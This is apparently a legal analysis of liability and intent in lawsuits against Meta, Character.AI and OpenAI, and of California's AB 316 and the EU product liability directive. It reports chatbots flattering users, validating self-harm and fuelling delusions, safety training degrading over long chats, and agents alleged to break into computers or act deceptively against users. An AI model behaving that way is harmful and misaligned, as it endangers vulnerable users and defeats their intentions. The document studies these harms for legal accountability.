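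Google separately argued that YouTube is a streaming platform and not really social media, which might explain why the jury gave it the smaller share. The companies also blamed the content K.G.M. had watched. If they were right, Section 230 would have protected them.

According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Zuckerberg suggested that people wouldn't keep using a product if they felt they were having a bad experience. If that were always true, continued use would be good evidence that a product is harmless, and a company could optimise for it without disregarding anyone's welfare. The companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are evidence against his claim, because enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed.

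### New Mexico's case and the settlement with the states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general had sued in 2023 after an undercover investigation into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press, one allegation was that Instagram's algorithms recommended the accounts of would-be abusers to children.

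The state's lawsuit against Meta is perhaps the clearest mixed case in the social media litigation. Meta chose to build a system that suggests accounts people might like, but it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted it to introduce children to abusers. The state didn't need to prove that anyone did. It sued under consumer-protection law and alleged, among other things, that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation. A company can intend to mislead the public about a harm it never wanted, and lawyers can test for that intent by comparing what staff wrote to each other with what the company told parents. They don't have to work out what anyone expected an algorithm to learn.

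In a larger case, dozens of state attorneys general alleged that Meta had purposely designed addictive features, knew it was exposing children to serious harm, and intentionally misled the public. The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled on 26 August without any finding. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day it was reached, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

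*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The sum shows that Meta placed a high value on ending the case, but a company might pay that much because it feared a jury, bad publicity or years of legal costs. Someone coding the case for a database should therefore not treat the settlement as evidence that Meta intended harm.

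The settlement with Meta includes changes that a court might not have been able to order on school districts' design claims. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6am, and no notifications at night or during school. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that school districts couldn't base design claims on the absence of such default limits or blocks, or on the timing of notifications.

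The deal leaves Meta's ranking system largely unchanged. Teenagers will be able to get a feed that isn't personalised only if they or their parents ask for it. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law criticised the deal for leaving alone the "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, said it doesn't cover infinite scroll either.

### From social media to chatbots

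The questions from the K.G.M. trial apply almost unchanged to the GPT-4o update. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which the update injured someone, who then sued OpenAI in California.

| Question | Evidence for the injured person | OpenAI's likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the design or operation negligent? | OpenAI rewarded approval and had no launch test for sycophancy | It ran several other checks and began to undo the update within three days |
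| Was the negligence a substantial factor in the harm? | The chat log shows what the model wrote just before the injury | The person was already unwell, or would have acted the same way |
| Did OpenAI know of the danger, or should it have? | Researchers had measured sycophancy since 2022 | Nobody had reason to expect more than annoying replies |
| Did it act with malice? | Staff had discussed sycophancy in HH by name, if the employees are right | The people who approved the release heard only of a vague unease |

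The injured person has a good chance on the first and third questions but a poor chance of proving malice unless the Slack messages are disclosed. Causation should be easier to argue than it was for K.G.M., who had to connect years of scrolling to her depression, because a chatbot's user may have a record of the sentence that encouraged a dangerous act.

Section 230 should also be much less of an obstacle. It protects services from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot's maker generates the replies. The defence may still have some force where users supply part of the content, as on apps that host user-written characters.

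However, an injured chatbot user can't rely on Kuhl's answer to the free-speech defence. She allowed the claims because the features were harmful regardless of what K.G.M. watched. If a chatbot's flattering replies lead someone to stop taking heart medication, their complaint is about what the chatbot wrote. The maker could argue that those replies are speech, and a ruling about infinite scroll would do little to rebut that argument.

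Some chatbot behaviour is both a feature and content. When a user says goodbye and a companion app replies that it has one more thing to tell them, the message works like autoplay. If a programmer wrote that reply into the app, the case would look much like K.G.M.'s. But if the model learned the behaviour in training, the injured person would have to prove that the company is responsible for what its system learned, which no one had to do in Los Angeles.

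## The Character.AI and ChatGPT lawsuits

Families who sue chatbot makers blame a death or a breakdown on what a model wrote, so they have to address whether the company intended that behaviour. They usually argue that the company designed it on purpose. Most of their claims are still allegations. Even in the best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court assumed that the mother's account was true and didn't test it.

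### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that imitate celebrities, fictional heroes or professionals such as therapists. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone and quit the basketball team. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, thought social media was the problem. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone, but he found it. He told the character he could come home to her right now, and the character's reply encouraged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

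Garcia sued Google, Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had developed a chatbot model at Google. Garcia alleges that Google refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the two men then left to build Character.AI on similar technology. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired both founders.

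In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case, so she considered only whether the law would give Garcia a remedy if her allegations were true. The order therefore contains no findings about what the app did to Sewell or what anyone intended.

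Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally don't count ideas, words or images as products. One court rejected a product claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone claimed the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

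Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The design complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. The content complaints included the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Conway connected the two, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

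That connection favours Garcia. Almost any chatbot reply depends on some design choice, so the exception for ideas might not exclude much. The human mannerisms also blur the division. A programmer can make three dots appear while a character is "typing", but the model generates a character's stammer or "Uhm". If a stammer counts as design, a lawyer could argue that habitual flattery does too. The company could reply that praising someone's decision to stop taking heart medication expresses an idea, whereas a stammer doesn't.

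### Free speech and the choice behind the words

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

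Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out people's decision to exclude a particular message with an AI tool whose owners simply tell it to remove "hateful" posts. If the tool determines what is hateful, Barrett suggested, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

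Free-speech protection may therefore depend on much the same question as intent, which is whether a person chose the message. A company that wants the protection has a reason to say it did choose the message, but that makes it harder to call a harmful reply an accident. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argued that the replies came from an "unpredictable, non-determinative system" that humans can't control, which makes the harm easier to call an accident. Yet she also blamed the company for how it had designed the app. The two arguments are compatible if the company's fault was to release a system it couldn't control. In that case the company intended the release and, at worst, disregarded the harm.

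On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the analysis in Conway's ruling cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the think tank AEI, also argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a point that people read chatbots' replies for information and ideas, much as they read books. But Conway only declined to decide early whether those replies are speech, and she could have reached a different answer later with more evidence.

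### What Garcia had to show about intent

Garcia's strict liability claims didn't require Character Technologies to have known of any defect. Her negligence claim required a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. The claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies required Google to have actual knowledge that the company was distributing a defective product. Carelessness or even recklessness would not have been enough.

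Conway thought the allegations could support such knowledge, because Google's own employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that she couldn't yet consider what Google had done to correct the problem after 2021. The warning was also about Google's prototype model, and knowing its risks isn't the same as knowing that another company's finished app is defective.

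Conway dismissed only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida accepts recklessness instead of intent for this claim, but it also requires "outrageous" conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact. Sewell had communicated with the characters only through screens. Conway added that any such conduct was directed at him and not at his mother, who wasn't present. Conway therefore didn't need to decide whether anyone had meant to cause distress.

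Another claim relied on a Florida law that makes it a crime to "intentionally" simulate sexual activity online when the person should know that a child under 16 is watching. Judge Conway let the claim continue because neither side had properly argued whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity. At trial, the lawyers would also have had to identify who intentionally simulated it. The model wrote the messages, the company trained the model, and a user of the app may have written the character.

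No jury decided the case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents didn't disclose the terms.

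### How Raine v. OpenAI pleads deliberate design

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and amended their complaint in October. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes Adam's death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and denies that it was a glitch. Lawyers for other plaintiffs have adopted this theory. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, who developed delusions, contains almost the same sentence. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also attributes a death to "deliberate design choices". A database coder who treated each complaint as separate evidence of intent would count one legal theory several times.

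The Raines' lawyers call several features deliberate, but OpenAI didn't choose all of them in the same sense.

| Feature | What the Raines allege | How directly OpenAI chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | ChatGPT stored details of Adam's personality and beliefs, and used them to keep him engaged | Directly: OpenAI built the feature and turned it on by default |
| Humanlike cues | ChatGPT wrote things like "I understand" and seemed to feel empathy | Partly: OpenAI asked for an empathetic tone, and the model composed the sentences |
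| Sycophancy | OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to validate users even in a crisis | Indirectly: training produced it, although the Model Spec discouraged it |
| Staying in the conversation | OpenAI told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" about mental health | Directly: OpenAI wrote the instruction |

The evidence on sycophancy is the weakest. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became too supportive because the company "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But OpenAI was explaining its April 2025 update, which it released after Adam's death. Failing to account for something also sounds more like an oversight than a plan.

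The best evidence of a deliberate choice is a series of written rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the subjects the model should refuse to discuss, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the Model Spec, which instructed the model to give people in distress space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of prohibited content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines allege that Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March.

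These documents prove that OpenAI changed its rules on purpose, but not why. The Raines say the company wanted more engagement. OpenAI might also have thought that a flat refusal would hurt someone who was reaching out for help. The new rules instructed the model to provide crisis resources, encourage people to seek support, and not encourage or enable self-harm. The old rule may also have been narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. The guidelines prohibited content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which a sympathetic reply to a suicidal teenager needn't do.

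The Raines are also suing Sam Altman personally. They allege that he brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing. This helps them meet the rule from the Pinto case that malice must belong to someone with authority over company policy. If the allegation is true, they don't have to show that a junior tester's warning reached the people in charge. They would still have to show that Altman knew what kind of harm the missing tests might have revealed.

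### The state of mind each claim needs

*News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, announced that the legal theory had changed from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". TIME reported that the change could increase the damages, but that the lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The theory therefore still depends on disregard of risk. "Intentional" describes the decision to change the rules, and the Raines don't allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted Adam to die.

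The complaint relies on different states of mind for different claims.

| Claim | State of mind about the danger |
| --- | --- |
| Strict liability for a design defect | None |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | None, if scientific knowledge at the time made the danger knowable |
| Negligent design | None, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Negligent failure to warn | OpenAI knew of the danger or should have known |
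| Unfair competition through misleading marketing | None stated, if the marketing was likely to deceive reasonable consumers |
| Unfair competition through breaking the criminal law on suicide | Someone "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide |
| Wrongful death, and Adam's own claims had he lived | Depends on which of the claims above succeeds |
| Punitive damages | Conscious disregard for users' safety |

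The Raines seek punitive damages only through the claims Adam himself could have brought. In their own wrongful-death claim, they seek compensation for losses such as his companionship.

The criminal law on suicide is the hardest to apply to a chatbot, because it requires someone to act deliberately. The Raines' lawyers attribute that mental state to GPT-4o rather than to OpenAI's staff. They write that the model gave Adam harmful advice "knowing" what the effect would be, and that a therapist or teacher who did the same would face prosecution. To succeed, they would have to persuade a court either that a model's deliberate act can count as the company's, or that a person at OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide. The complaint offers little evidence that anyone at the company did.

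Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that four other ChatGPT suits use the same criminal law to support negligence claims. One of them, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, also alleges a violation of the manslaughter law.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. The company promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to start with the facts and make its case respectfully. Its answer has four main parts.

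OpenAI's first argument is misuse. TechSpot quotes its claim that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. "Unforeseeable" is hard to accept, because OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to people with suicidal thoughts. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). That also overstates the case, since the same instructions told the model not to enable self-harm.

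OpenAI also cites its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output. These terms would be more persuasive if OpenAI had enforced them. The Raines allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. They add that ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Adam was also 16, and in the Character.AI case, Garcia argued that contracts her son made as a minor didn't bind him.

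OpenAI says the full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. This is a serious point, because some people with such a history die by suicide without ever talking to a chatbot. But the jury may need to find only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, and a history of suicidal thoughts can make someone more vulnerable to encouragement. Adam's disclosure was also a reason for ChatGPT's responses to be cautious.

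OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Over several months, that could be a small share of ChatGPT's replies, since the Raines allege that he was sending more than 300 messages a day in his last weeks. The figure helps OpenAI more in arguing against punitive damages, because a company that built safeguards which often worked looks less indifferent than one that built none, even if the safeguards were inadequate.

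### Where the cases stood in December 2026

California has coordinated its ChatGPT cases in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the Shamblin and Brooks suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases at the start, whereas Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) describes an initial batch of ten. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports four more private suits from 14 October that Tech Justice Law expects to join the proceeding.

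The court found that the cases share questions of law and fact and are complex enough to handle together, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Coordinating the cases doesn't decide who is right, but it matters for evidence of intent because many of the plaintiffs need the same records. If the court orders OpenAI to produce its staff's messages about sycophancy, for example, lawyers in several cases could use them. Each family would still have to show what ChatGPT did to their relative and which version did it.

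Other plaintiffs have sued in federal court, including in a case over a murder-suicide. In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

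That argument is about one user's plan, so it could defeat a claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody, but it doesn't fully answer a claim about design. Ford didn't know that a Galaxie would hit Lilly Gray's Pinto, only that Pinto fuel tanks leaked in such crashes. OpenAI has a better argument about causation than Ford had, because the shooter decided to attack people, whereas the Galaxie's driver hit the Pinto by accident. But OpenAI's terms of use can't help it much against people who were shot and may never have agreed to them.

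The ruling in Garcia shows that design claims against a chatbot can survive a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't bind the judges in California. It also offers little guidance on learned flattery, because Garcia's main design claims concerned age checks, missing controls and humanlike characters. The allegations have since spread beyond suicide. In November 2026, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* described a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. This suit, too, alleges that OpenAI puts engagement before safety.

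### The states' case: what OpenAI said about safety

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits in their own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims.

In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also say OpenAI created a façade of safety, citing an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They allege that whistleblowers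 gave the company reason to know of the dangers.

A deception claim compares what a company said with what was true and, where knowledge matters, with what the company knew. It doesn't depend on whether anyone designed the chatbot to flatter. The Raine complaint contains figures that show how this could work. OpenAI's published results for its later model GPT-5 indicate that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in longer conversations. Suppose a company that has run only the single-question test advertises that its chatbot reliably refuses to give such instructions. Its claim is honest but wrong. If it repeats the claim after seeing the result for longer conversations, it is knowingly misleading people, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

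An honest company may still be liable under Florida's consumer-protection law. The elements Conway listed are a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, and none of them requires intent. But she required Garcia to identify the deceptive statements precisely, because the claim resembled fraud. Garcia could point to characters that insisted they were real people and to others described as licensed therapists. A state suing over a vague word such as "safe" may have more trouble, since OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person takes it to mean that nothing will ever go wrong.

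Sycophancy has a smaller role in these suits. The states cite it, along with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. This is also the Raines' theory, and it is weak in both cases because plaintiffs must prove what the company wanted. The claims about safety statements can succeed without that proof.

A deception claim over the April 2025 GPT-4o update would concern what OpenAI told the public. A state could argue that users took the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy as a description of how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI could answer that the document sets out its intentions and doesn't promise results. A state might also object that OpenAI's 2 May account didn't mention GG's remaining sycophancy, but that claim would probably be weak because Altman acknowledged the problem in public.

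### Agents that act against their users

The October suits also concern "rogue" AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The states allege that agents have committed computer crimes or acted deceptively or maliciously against the user's intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

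These claims don't fit the theory of deliberate design very well. A company benefits when its chatbot flatters users, because they like it and come back. It has a much less obvious reason to want an agent that disobeys a paying customer or breaks into a computer. Such behaviour is closer to a purely emergent failure, and a lawyer would do better to focus on what OpenAI knew from its tests and what it told customers. Iowa's count about testing takes this approach. If the tests revealed the problem and OpenAI released the agent anyway, the harm could be one that OpenAI disregarded, even though nobody designed the agent to misbehave.

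### Deliberate choice or unforeseen flaw?

The Raines' lawyers give more than one explanation of why ChatGPT's safeguards failed. On the day the family first sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training may "degrade" in long conversations. In the amended complaint, the lawyers call this a distraction from the deliberate removal of the refusal rule. Ten paragraphs later, they list the same degradation as a reason the product was less safe than consumers would expect.

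The lawyers have a good reason to plead both. Plaintiffs can generally offer alternative theories, and the theories have different advantages.

| Explanation | Relation to the harm | What it could win | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI removed the refusal rule to increase engagement | Disregarded, if it knew the danger | Compensation and punitive damages | The documents prove the change but not the motive |
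| OpenAI knew that safeguards weakened in long conversations and kept selling the model | Disregarded | Compensation and punitive damages | OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", which leaves the date unclear |
| The safeguards weakened and OpenAI hadn't noticed | Unforeseen | Compensation under strict liability | Punitive damages are out of reach |

The second explanation may be the most promising. It requires proof only that the relevant people at OpenAI knew of a serious fault before Adam died and left it in place, whether or not the company wanted engagement at any cost. A dated test result could establish this more convincingly than an argument about the company's motives. It also matters little for this purpose whether the fault came from a design choice or emerged in training.

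The third explanation, that safeguards weaken in long conversations, is the easiest to prove, but the Raines must still link it to Adam's injury. That is harder because they also say ChatGPT often gave him no warning even in a first exchange. If so, weakening over a long conversation can't explain those replies. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, and uses the figure to show that it took care. But the figure also suggests that the safeguards worked some of the time, which is consistent with their failing later and could help the family prove a defect.

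Arguing first that OpenAI acted deliberately carries some risk. If jurors hear for weeks that the company chose engagement over a boy's life and don't believe it, they may trust the lawyers less on the simpler claim that the product was unsafe. But lawyers have a reason besides punitive damages to take that risk. After Garcia, a claim is more likely to stay within product law if lawyers describe the chatbot's behaviour as a design choice, because a court may treat the chatbot's words alone as ideas, which product law doesn't cover.

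The choice of explanation also affects what a court might order. The Raines want ChatGPT to refuse requests about suicide methods, with no way for users to get around the refusal, and to end such conversations automatically. Those remedies make sense if the main fault was a rule that OpenAI changed. If the main fault was training that became less effective over hundreds of messages, OpenAI would also need to test and train its models on conversations as long as Adam's.

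## Statutes that do not ask for intent: California and the European Union

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops companies from arguing that their AI acted on its own. That argument is not one of OpenAI's main defences in the Raine case. The European Union (EU) goes further with a new directive on defective products, which can make a company liable for behaviour it neither wanted nor expected. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, but it is less clear about intent because the ban contains the word "purposefully".

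### The argument that AB 316 removes

Someone whose carelessness contributes to an injury can sometimes escape liability if an independent cause intervenes. Suppose a garage leaves a customer's car unlocked, and a thief takes it and deliberately runs someone over. The garage could argue that the thief caused the injury. An AI company might similarly argue that its model acted autonomously in causing harm.

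Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 created, a defendant may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers a business that puts another company's chatbot on its website.

Air Canada tried something like this defence in a case that began in 2022. Its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the case and says there are no examples of the defence succeeding. The California Legislature's *Concurrence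 in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for the state Assembly, calls the bill "largely preemptive".

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the original bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of 2 September 2025 that clarified this. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For the man who stopped taking his heart medication, the law would work roughly like this:

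| The company's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| The model decided by itself to congratulate him, so the company didn't cause the harm | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that rewarding approval would make the model dangerous | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| He had already made up his mind and would have stopped anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| His doctor never told him that stopping was dangerous | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |
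| The chatbot's benefits outweigh this risk | Yes, as an answer to a claim of design defect |

The first two arguments both rely on the fact that nobody specified the flattery. The company can use that fact to show that it took reasonable care, but not to argue that the model, rather than the company, is to blame. Jurors may find it hard to distinguish the two arguments.

The Assembly analysis blurs them too. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software, and a self-driving car accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that the AI acted unforeseeably. But the final wording expressly still allows evidence about foreseeability, and a court would give more weight to the wording than to the analysis. The company would probably lose anyway, because road closures are common and a reasonable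 company would have tested for them.

TechNet also objected that the bill would create strict liability. That seems wrong, at least for the final version, because the injured person must still prove every part of a claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it wouldn't make cases easier to prove. The law may matter more for AI agents than for chatbots, because a company has more reason to blame the AI when an agent breaks into a computer against its user's wishes than when a chatbot flatters people.

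By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on AB 316. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco are a likely place for a first ruling, but many of them concern events before the law took effect. California statutes don't normally apply to past events unless the legislature makes clear that they do. The families could reply that AB 316 only limits what a defendant may argue at a trial held after it took effect.

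### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would do more than remove a defence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. Courts would then no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, as Judge Conway had to in the Character.AI case.

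Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. An injured person could win on any of them without proving that the developer intended harm.

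An injured person who claims careless design would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. This is harder for them than California's risk-benefit test, under which the company has to justify its design. Only the developer can easily retrain a chatbot to test an alternative. The bill would make proof easier in some cases. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and a defect could be inferred from some incidents.

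The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier, which could raise concerns about fairness, according to National Law Review. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley responds that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, so AI should be no different. Unlike the broken toy, however, a chatbot that flatters people may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

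Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but by June WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Europe's rule for unexpected behaviour

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The directive replacing the 1985 law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither law until a correction in May 2026.

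The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Its recitals, which explain the articles and guide judges without binding them, mention AI systems by name but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The publisher of a medical e-book that gives the wrong dose isn't liable under the directive, but the maker of a faulty dosage calculator can be.

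A chatbot's reply resembles both information and software. The company in the heart-medication case could argue that the man relied on bad information, as he might have from a book. He could answer that he is complaining about software that produces such replies for anyone who seems to want them. His argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover very little of what chatbots do, but European courts will have to decide.

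A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Judges must consider all the circumstances, including any ability of the product to keep learning after release. Under the recital on this factor, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" is still responsible when that behaviour hurts someone. This is the most direct response in any of these laws to a company that calls a harm emergent. On this view, releasing such a product is itself a design choice.

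The recital only partly fits the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI trained the flattery into the model before release. Someone injured by a similar update today would rely on the general test of what the public can expect. When the flattery began would seldom matter, because a manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by proving that a later update introduced the defect.

A chatbot released in 2025 stays under the old directive unless a later update modifies it substantially. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, an update is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment. A maker that did foresee the change there may therefore keep its product under the old directive.

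Several of OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case would be weaker under the directive. A company can't limit its liability by contract or make an unsafe product safe by listing its possible side effects. Foreseeable use includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the recitals give the behaviour of children as an example. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because somebody else was also at fault. If the man's doctor had also failed to warn him, the chatbot's maker would still owe him the full amount, though national law might let it recover part of that from the doctor.

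The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, this means damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. A psychotic episode would normally qualify. Someone who merely felt too attached to a chatbot probably couldn't claim, nor could someone who lost their savings on a business plan the chatbot had praised, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

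### Who has to prove what

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must create for the purpose. For example, a judge could order a chatbot maker to compile its test results on sycophancy into a readable table. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets.

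The directive also contains presumptions, which let a court treat one fact as established once the injured person has shown another. The company can try to rebut each of them.

| What the court needs to see | What it then presumes | In the heart-medication case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The company refuses to produce its tests for sycophancy |
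| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Possible, if a rule against manipulation counts as a product safety rule |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect | Unlikely, since a flattering reply looks much like any other |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Plausible, because he did what the chatbot had praised |
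| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | He can't examine the training, but he has the chat log |

The last presumption could make the biggest difference for trained models. The recitals list machine learning among the reasons why proof may be too difficult, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics cause the difficulty. Suppose a national court normally needs to be about 90% sure, and the man's evidence makes a defect 60% likely. He would lose under the usual standard, but the presumption could let him win unless the company produced something better. (The directive gives no percentages, and these are invented.)

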